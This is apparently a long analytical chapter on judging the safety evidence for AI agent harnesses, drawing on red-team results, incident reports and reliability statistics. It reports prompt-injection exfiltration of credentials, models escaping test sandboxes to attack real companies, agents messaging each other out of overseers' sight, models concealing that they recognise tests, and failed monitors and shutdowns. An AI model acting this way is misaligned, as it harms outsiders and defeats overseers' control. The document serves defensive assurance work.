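In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prepared prompt in Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine instructions, but it also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

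The 96% measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often attacks of this kind succeed, so it is not comparable with the 0.1% for Opus 4.7. It also doesn't measure how many employees would fall for the trick. But one reliable attack is enough to refute the claim that the model by itself prevents such a leak. Anthropic explains that its defences inside the model rely on what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user.

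Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have held, namely a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach and a network filter that blocks the upload regardless of the reason for it. That conclusion follows from how such limits work, and a company can check it on its own harness with an enforcement test, submitting the same file read and upload directly, with fake credentials, to see whether both fail. The model plays no part in this test, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the prompt is.

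In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model decides which of the agent's commands to approve so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic, it catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked. It also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The 83% figure covers misbehaviour by the model, not prompt injection.

It also doesn't show how often harm will occur. If an agent took 100 overeager actions in a year, about 17 would get through, compared with about 1,700 if it took 10,000. Some of these would be harmless, but others might not be. A check that misses one action in six can make harm rarer, but it can't support a claim that a forbidden action never happens. Anthropic presents the check as a layer to use inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for the sandbox.

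### Harm behind a correct answer

A red team also needs a reliable way to recognise harm. In the 2026 competition, a judge who read only the agents' final messages would have missed most successful attacks, because hiding the harm was part of the goal. HarnessAudit, an audit of harnesses by Liu and colleagues, found that harm can also stay hidden when there is no attacker.

The tasks are ordinary requests in fields such as finance, healthcare and office work. Each task comes with the files and records the agent needs, along with plausible decoys outside its scope. The system logs every tool call, file or record access, and message between agents, using channels the agents can't alter. After the run, it checks the logs against rules that no agent saw while working.

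Agents that completed more of their tasks tended to stay within bounds less well. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest completion score, 0.82 out of 1, but scored only 0.21 for keeping to the permitted files and records. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, scored 0.56 and 0.71 on the same two measures. The typical mistake was to use a suitable tool on the wrong file or record. The second measure weights violations by severity, so 0.21 does not mean that 79% of runs broke a rule.

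The main results come from teams of agents, which share information and interfere with each other. Single agents did much better, scoring 0.85 for files and records against 0.63 for teams. The office agent works alone, so the single-agent result is the closer comparison.

HarnessAudit also shows why a model's result in one harness doesn't carry over to another. GPT-5.4 scored higher on task completion in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenClaw (0.76 against 0.66) but lower on staying within its bounds (0.34 against 0.53), because it took many more actions. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on both measures when moved from OpenClaw to Claude Code. Nobody could have predicted both changes from the OpenClaw results alone.

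Because the grading rules stayed hidden during the run, Liu and colleagues' scores mainly measure whether the agents respected a sensible scope. They don't test whether a boundary with those rules in its policy would have stopped the same violations. For the mail-order company, the results are a reason to write a narrow policy, since a capable agent with broad access will probably open files it doesn't need.

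### When the red team finds nothing

Anderson held that if the tiger teams fail to break in, the system's security remains unknown. He is right about whether any successful attack exists, but a failed attack can still show that a team with a certain skill, access, time and budget did not find a way in. The value of that result depends on how the team's skill and resources compare with a real attacker's.

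The choice of attacks alone can decide the result of a red-teaming test. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them against every model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model with freely downloadable weights, succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. A red team that used only the Qwen attacks would have reported that Opus withstood every attack, although participants in the same competition had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

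To avoid helping attackers, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of the attacks. All 95 had worked against Qwen, and none had transferred to any of the closed models tested. A vendor that runs this set against one of those closed models should therefore expect every attack to fail, which would not be evidence of safety.

A clean result may also apply to only one way of using the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. The same model had the 78.6% attack success rate in the graphical interface, and the rate was still 57.1% with safeguards on. If the mail-order company let its agent operate the carrier's website through a browser, it would learn very little from the coding result.

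Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) stated that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so these tests could no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI therefore trained another model to carry out attacks. The progress on these tests is real, but defences generally look weaker once attackers adapt to them.

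When a vendor reports that its red team found nothing, the company should ask who the testers were, what they could see, how many attempts they made and whether they changed their approach after failing. Testers who have only the finished product may spend their whole budget looking for the weakest point, which a team that knows the policy and the source code can target directly. The number of attempts is easy to inflate by repeating a weak attack, which does little to make the test stronger.

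When a red team fails to break a system, the most useful thing to know is whether the same team broke something comparable. The competition's participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, so their failure to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of those scenarios is evidence about the model and not just about the participants. A vendor can run a similar check by giving its red team a second harness with a known flaw, without revealing which of the two has it. If the team misses the flaw, its failure to find problems in the real product is weak evidence that the product is safe.

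A series of trials with no failures gives a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. That limit applies only to trials of the same kind, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tries a new kind of attack.

### Models that suspect a test

A clean result is harder to trust if the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

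Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to try to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers know that the audit result may be off but can't correct it.

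Reading what a model writes may not reveal that it has recognized a test, either. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A red team that searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would have found only a small fraction of the cases.

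A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a case in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the situation was simulated. A model that can wrongly conclude that real people are simulated may make the same mistake in deployment.

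If the mail-order company wants to know whether the model would misuse customer data unprompted, a test that finds no misuse is weak evidence when the model suspected it was being tested. The company can make the test more realistic, with believable customers and a normal workload, but it can't be sure that the model took it for real use. An enforcement test doesn't have this problem, because the boundary compares each request with the policy in the same way whatever the model believes. A refused upload in a test is therefore good evidence that the same harness, with the same policy, would refuse the same upload in real use.

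## What incidents in deployment and testing show

An incident report avoids one weakness of a red-team test because nobody planned the failure it describes. It can still mislead, because the people who write it rarely know how many times the same system worked properly or how many similar failures they missed.

How useful an incident report is as evidence depends on four details. The sub-claim that failed shows what kind of repair would help and which other products may share the weakness. How the failure was discovered matters because a failure that a victim happened to notice is more worrying than one that triggered an alarm. The time to discovery matters because a long delay makes any earlier period without known incidents less reassuring. The exposure is needed to calculate a rate.

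Suppose a customer tells the mail-order company in September that the office agent posted the customer's address on a public website in March. The company's monitoring missed that leak for six months, so the company now has much less reason to believe that there were no other leaks.

### Four weaknesses in Anthropic's products

In May 2026, Anthropic described several weaknesses in its own agent products, including one in how Claude Code starts. When a user opens a folder of code, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. It used to read the folder's settings before asking, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. Whoever wrote the folder's contents could therefore run commands on the user's computer before the user had answered. Outsiders reported three flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it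 processes the settings.

The trust question itself worked, but the sub-claim of complete mediation failed because the commands took effect before the question appeared. Saltzer and Schroeder's version of the principle covers start-up to prevent this kind of failure. A soundness proof can easily miss such a flaw, because it begins at the harness's initial state and doesn't cover what the program did before reaching that state.

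Another weakness let data leave through an approved destination. Claude Cowork's network filter has to allow traffic to Anthropic's own service for the product to work. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter let the files through because their destination was on its approved list. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

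This was a failure of policy adequacy, because the policy listed destinations but the harm depended on whose account received the files. Anthropic now treats approval of a domain as permission to use every function the domain offers, and its filter accepts only requests that belong to the user's own session. The office agent would have the same weakness if anyone could open an account with the parcel carrier and receive documents through it.

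Claude Cowork ran Claude in a virtual machine, whose isolation also kept out the security software that many companies run on employees' computers to spot attacks. That software could detect only one opaque process. This didn't leak anything by itself or falsify any of the five sub-claims, but it made it harder for a company to find out whether one of them had failed. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company with very strong isolation may therefore record few incidents partly because it can observe so little.

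The last weakness was in how people used the permission prompts. Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of them. If a safety argument relies on users to consider each request, their habits fall under deployment match. However, the approval rate doesn't measure harm. If 1% of the requests were harmful, users could have approved all of those or none of them and still approved 93% overall.

Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox in which most work needs no approval, which cut prompts by 84%. It also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often. These users may be supervising whole runs instead of single steps, which could be sensible but requires them to notice when a run goes wrong.

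Anthropic concludes that across its products "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws". The standard primitives are widely used isolation software, such as the hypervisors that run virtual machines. The start-up flaw fits this conclusion well, but the approved-destination case fits less well. Anthropic blames its home-built filter for that case, yet the filter applied its rule correctly, and a mature commercial filter with the same list of approved destinations would have let the same files through.

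### Test environments with an open route

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in laboratories. To measure hacking ability, AI companies switch off some safeguards and have a model break into a simulated computer to retrieve hidden data. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an office agent would attack somebody. They are more useful as evidence about isolation, as long as misconfiguration, where somebody leaves a route open by mistake, is separated from broken isolation, where the agent gets through a closed route.

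In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all misconfigurations. In seven runs, four Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. One outside partner had built all the exercises. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described three of the cases in July. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

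Deployment match failed first, because the test environment was not sealed as the testers thought. Complete mediation then failed because nothing restricted the agent's internet access. These cases show that a correct proof of a sandbox's design can be useless if nobody checks that the sandbox is closed, but they provide almost no evidence about how strong a closed sandbox is. Anthropic's own list of measures that could have helped includes checking every internet route before the tests and monitoring the tests live.

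Anthropic found the cases only because it looked for them. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and found three cases by the next day. The two victims it could reach at first had noticed nothing. The review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found those transcripts and a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

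Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it called them closer to a harness and operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The basic facts of the three incidents had changed much less than the account of their cause. This is to be expected with early incident reports, because causes usually take longer to establish than events.

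The revised explanation doesn't rule out the test environment as a cause. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is plausible, but it assumes that the isolation would have held.

### Isolation that agents broke

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. The models were supposed to have network access only to an internal service for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

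OpenAI's later technical report shows that several sub-claims failed. Correct enforcement failed because the package service, which was meant to handle only package requests, let other traffic through. Sound foundations failed when agents took full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, and again when they exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Policy adequacy failed because agents could store files in the package service and used them to leave messages for one another. At first, they did this using only the access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

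The report also contains a detailed record of missed chances:

- By 26 May, agents in a training run had reached the internet through the package service. Around that time, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop.
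- On 5 July, after the package service had failed under the agents' activity, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.
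- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found evidence linking its models to the attack. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July.

OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert is especially useful evidence because it shows that a monitor can work without preventing any harm. The repairs in early July closed the known routes, but the agents found a new one within a day of the restart. Fixing every reported flaw therefore gives a vendor good evidence about those flaws but much weaker evidence about any others.

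This incident also weakens Anthropic's conclusion about mature isolation. The package service was another company's product, not one OpenAI had built for the purpose, and Linux is about as mature as system software gets. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of its own red-teaming agents. However, a package service is designed mainly to deliver software, not to contain an attacker, and OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet from the virtual machine it had taken over. Mature isolation is probably still a better choice than new code written by the vendor. But its record comes mostly from human attackers, and may not carry over to many agents that work continuously and share what they find.

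Meta and Google also confirmed incidents in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. These confirmations establish that the incidents happened, but to assign them to a sub-claim, a reader would also need to know which routes the testers had closed and how the models got out.

### A shutdown that failed

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the filtering of its network traffic and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. This looks like a failure of complete mediation, in which one kind of traffic bypassed an otherwise working control. If the filter did examine that traffic and wrongly let it through, it was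 a failure of correct enforcement instead. The case also falls between misconfiguration and broken isolation, because OpenAI had tried to close the route, but the agent used a remaining gap without breaking anything.

OpenAI's safety case for an RL training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model did reach the internet and that monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, so detection was of little use until somebody stopped the run.

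The 15 minutes still compare well with July, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. This may be partly because OpenAI had since extended its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that OpenAI had not previously monitored every training or testing job that used tools. However, two incidents can't establish a trend, and the agents in them did very different things.

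OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current controls. Its most capable models train without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

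The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so if detection again took 15 minutes, an agent would have more than 15 minutes to act. That is a large improvement on two and three-quarter hours, but uploading a customer list may take only a few seconds, so a fast shutdown can limit many kinds of damage without preventing a leak. The September failure is a reason to ask for test results as well as a description of the control. The mail-order company could ask its vendor when it last stopped a running agent, how long that took, and how many earlier attempts had failed.

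### A study that counted its runs

None of these reports supplies a useful rate, because none gives the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred. Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its September search found seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because the search included a vast number of transcripts from work that had nothing to do with hacking, and many of those runs could never have led to such an incident.

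In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute ran the test 122 times with several models and found such action in ten runs, or 8.2%, Cyber Daily reports. It counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by one model. That model, Mythos 5, acted without permission in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

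The pooled figure of 8.2% therefore combines a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 with a rate of 1.3% (1 of 79 runs) for all the other models together. At the Mythos 5 rate, about 26 of the 122 runs would have included unsanctioned action. That rate is itself imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, so no agent had to break out. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute also listed the lack of instructions about what the agents must not do online as a possible factor. The policy adequacy sub-claim failed because the test environment allowed actions that could harm outsiders. UK AISI has since improved its sandboxing and monitoring. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

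The study found unsanctioned action in 8.2% of runs, but this figure does not measure harm. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into other people's software and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's conclusion that the agents' attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no real-world harm.

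The figure is also specific to this test. UK AISI counted only runs from the evaluation where it had discovered the problem. If its other cybersecurity tests contained no such actions, including them would lower the rate. The agents also had a hacking task, open internet access and weakened safeguards, so the result can't be applied to an office agent that answers questions about late parcels. The mail-order company can still use the method, which is to fix the configuration, record every run, define the event, and count the runs in which it occurs.

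### Why incident counts are not rates

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on much more than safety. Let N be the number of tasks, p the chance that a task causes harm, d the chance that somebody detects the harm, and r the chance that whoever detects it makes it public. If these chances are the same for every task, the expected number of public incidents is

N × p × d × r.

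Usually, only the number of public incidents is known. Suppose a vendor has reported two leaks in a year. If its customers ran a million tasks and every leak became public, the rate was two per million. If they ran 100,000 tasks and only one leak in ten became public, the rate was about 200 per million. The public record is the same in both cases, although the leak rate is 100 times as high in the second.

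Detection varies greatly, as the table shows.

| Failure | Main sub-claim that failed | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's early reading of settings | Complete mediation | Reports from outsiders | Not stated |
| Claude Cowork's uploads to an approved service | Policy adequacy | Report from an outsider | Not stated |
| Anthropic's open test environments | Deployment match | Review of old transcripts | Up to about seven months |
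| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Correct enforcement and sound foundations | Hugging Face's own detection, then an alert at OpenAI | 11 days from internet access to OpenAI's alert |
| OpenAI's September escape | Complete mediation, probably | Automatic monitoring | Up to 15 minutes |
| UK AISI's cybersecurity test | Policy adequacy | The institute's staff noticed unusual activity | Up to three days |

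Failures of policy adequacy are probably the most under-reported, because the boundary allows the harmful action and so raises no alarm. Anthropic notes that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. If a complaint letter led the office agent to put a customer's address in a permitted message to the carrier, the company's records would look normal.

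Better monitors would help, but they can still miss incidents. Anthropic ran its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which reads the model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also treated the targets as simulated, based on the model's argument that they were. Detection can therefore fail for the same reason as the model's own judgement. Because these results cover only three known cases, they don't measure what share of unknown cases the monitors would catch.

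Disclosure is also selective, so counts of public incidents can be too low. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to exchange messages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that outside researchers documented the activity and OpenAI then acknowledged it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company had kept the incident from the public while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and was now working on rules for disclosing such cases.

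Comparing companies by their number of reported incidents is risky. Anthropic has a longer list of public incidents than many of its competitors partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A company that never searched could have an empty list. Customers who choose the vendor with the fewest reported incidents may reward the one that looks least carefully, and they give every vendor a reason to publish less.

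One confirmed escape shows that a configuration can fail, however many tests it has passed. A count of confirmed incidents is also a minimum. If the mail-order company finds three leaks in 100,000 tasks, at least three occurred, and it may have missed others. A few leaks can therefore be enough to reject a claimed rate of one per 100,000 tasks, but a low count can't confirm that rate unless the company also knows what share of leaks it would have noticed.

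## How far a clean record carries, and what a change undoes

Suppose the office agent has completed 30,000 sessions, each taking one employee's task from question to final answer, and nobody has found a leak. This record makes high leak rates implausible, though it can't prove that leaks never happen. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a session leaks customer data. If p is the same for every session and the sessions are independent, the chance that n sessions in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier the company must have been. By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is the value for which

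(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n sessions without a leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 3/n. For 30,000 clean sessions, that bound is one leak in 10,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million clean sessions, or 30 years at the company's 100,000 tasks a year. The company's actual claim, no more than one leak in 100,000 tasks, needs 300,000 clean sessions, or three years.

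The actual leak rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the record doesn't rule out a rate of one in 10,000, which would mean ten leaks a year. Claiming the same limit with 99% confidence requires more sessions, because the 99% bound is about 4.6/n. A single leak would change the 3 in the 95% bound to about 4.7, so the company would need about 474,000 sessions with no second leak to support its claim.

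Real sessions are often not independent. If the 30,000 sessions consist of 300 questions that employees asked 100 times each, the record may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which support only a claim that the harm rate is below one in 100. Attacks can also link sessions, since an instruction planted in an agent's memory can affect every later session.

### Leaks that nobody noticed

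The company can count only the leaks it notices. If it notices a share d of them, the chance that a session produces a leak it notices is p × d. The rule of three limits that product, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n × d), which the company can't calculate without some idea of d. If it notices one leak in ten, the upper bound from its 30,000 sessions is one in 1,000.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Some side effects are discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is to estimate the frequency of such an effect by applying the rule of three to the patients studied, not by counting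 voluntary reports. This can overstate how common a rare effect is, but the number of patients is at least known.

The mail-order company could similarly inspect a random sample of sessions closely. If it checked 3,000 sessions thoroughly enough to catch any leak and found none, it would have the same bound of one in 1,000 as it gets from 30,000 sessions when it notices one leak in ten. It could also plant harmless test leaks of invented customer data and count how many its monitors catch. That would measure d only for the kinds of leak its staff thought to plant, which may be easier to catch than others.

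Waymo's safety record for its driverless cars measures crashes against miles driven. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. US regulators require the company to report every crash with an alleged injury, yet it judges each new software release by a separate safety case rather than by this record.

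### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Some failures are so harmful that even one in a million is too many. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

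They asked what a period of perfect operation implies about the next one. Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a clean period of any length gives only even odds of another equally long. Applied to sessions, the formula gives the office agent, after 30,000 clean sessions, an even chance of another 30,000 but only a 23% chance (30,000/130,000) of a clean year of 100,000 tasks. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

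In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a conventional life test would take. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

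Engineers fix the bugs they find during testing, so the failure rate falls. But testing tends to reveal the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain take longer and longer to appear. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to calculate how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed, assuming that the failure rate would keep falling with each fix as it had so far. The answers ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

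As an exception, Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish very low failure rates if a system rarely receives inputs in use but a tester can run them quickly. A system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. This exception matters for a harness because a policy engine is also quick to test. Cedar's production code takes about 10 microseconds per decision, so it could make three billion decisions in a little over eight hours on one processor. If all of them were correct, the upper bound on its error rate would be one in a billion decisions, for inputs like those in the test. Running three billion sessions of a whole agent is not feasible, because each involves many calls to a language model.

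In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and accept that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. But they say the main worry then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. After three billion clean tests, an oracle that accepts wrong answers is a much more likely explanation than luck. They also argue that the limit on what can be claimed depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They therefore reject a common reading of their earlier work, that no software can support a claim better than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

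### What prior evidence would have to add

The formula above assumes an observer who starts with no opinion. Littlewood and Strigini's general version also allows for knowledge from before the test. In its simplest form, this knowledge counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, and after t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a failure reaches 50% over the next b + t₀ hours. Someone who wants that period to be a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, needs b to be 999,000, so almost all of the confidence has to come from before the test.

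A vendor might cite its track record as evidence that its next product will succeed. If all n products built with a development method have succeeded, an observer who started with no opinion would put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

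Proof can add more assurance. In 1993, they thought that it might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. AWS's verified authorization engine, which agreed with its predecessor on about 10¹⁵ live requests, suggests that deciding whether a policy allows a request may now be such a problem, though a whole harness is not.

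By 2011, the two were describing proof and careful development as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that software contains no relevant fault at all. Unlike a low failure rate, this gives a minimum chance of failure-free operation that doesn't fall with use. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company is 90% sure its boundary has no error that could cause a leak. The chance that the boundary never causes one is then at least 90%, whether the company uses it for one year or twenty. If the boundary instead causes a leak in one task in 100,000, and the company runs 100,000 tasks a year, the chance of a year without a leak is 37%, and the chance of 20 such years is practically zero.

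The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The bug hunts in CompCert and the three verified distributed systems are useful evidence, but they cover too few systems to give a percentage for a new harness.

### When someone chooses the inputs

All of these calculations assume that future sessions resemble past ones, but an attacker deliberately changes the environment. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for another environment.

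Suppose three of the office agent's 30,000 clean sessions involved a complaint letter with hidden instructions, and all three attacks failed. The company has 30,000 trials of ordinary work but only three of attacks, and three failed attacks are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. If an attacker sends 50 copies of a better letter next month and half of them work, the company will have 25 leaks, although its record supported a rate of one in 10,000. If nobody attacked during those 30,000 sessions, the record contains no information about attacks, and more sessions of the same kind would not help.

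An attacker also looks for the rare input that fails. If a sentence that misleads the agent appears in only one ordinary session in a million, the company may never see it, but an attacker who finds it can put it in every letter. Anthropic's red-team prompt, which worked 24 times out of 25, shows that the average session is a poor guide to the worst one. The Good-Turing estimate for fuzzing has the same limit, because it also assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

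A clean record is much better evidence about accidents than about attacks. It can put an upper limit on our estimate of how often an honest employee's careless request, or the model's misbehaviour in ordinary work, leads to a leak. The record applies only to the configuration that produced it.

### What each change leaves standing

The table shows which evidence about the office agent survives when one part changes and the rest stays the same.

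| Change | Proof about the boundary | Fuzzing of the boundary | Red-team score for the whole agent | Clean record in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| New harness code | Survives if the proof still checks and still covers every route | Needs repeating if the boundary changed | Needs repeating | Starts again |
| Edited policy | Survives for enforcement, but not for properties of the old policy | Survives for the policy engine | Needs repeating for newly allowed actions | Survives in part |
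| New or altered tool | Survives for the old routes only | Survives for the old tools only | Needs repeating | Starts again |
| Different users | Survives | Survives | Survives for attacks that don't depend on the user | Starts again for harm that depends on the user |

Read strictly, the last column limits what a company can claim about a product that changes often. If a vendor updated the harness every week, the company would run about 1,900 tasks on each version, and a week without leaks would show only that the leak rate is probably below about one in 640. To claim more, the company has to argue that a particular update could not have affected leaks, which is easier when updates are small and the harness keeps its parts separate.

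### A new model

Moon and Varshney's proof holds whatever actions the model requests, so a new model can't invalidate it. A new model can't invalidate an enforcement test either, because the test doesn't involve the model. The new model's tool-call format still needs checking, because a different format may require changes to the code that parses the calls, which a proof usually doesn't cover.

A red-team score depends on the model's behaviour, which can change sharply between versions. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate for Mythos 5 was more than twelve times that for Mythos 5.2, which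 nearly matched Opus 5.5, a model from a different product line. A company that tested its agent with Opus 5.5 and then switched to Mythos 5 could not have predicted the increase from its old score.

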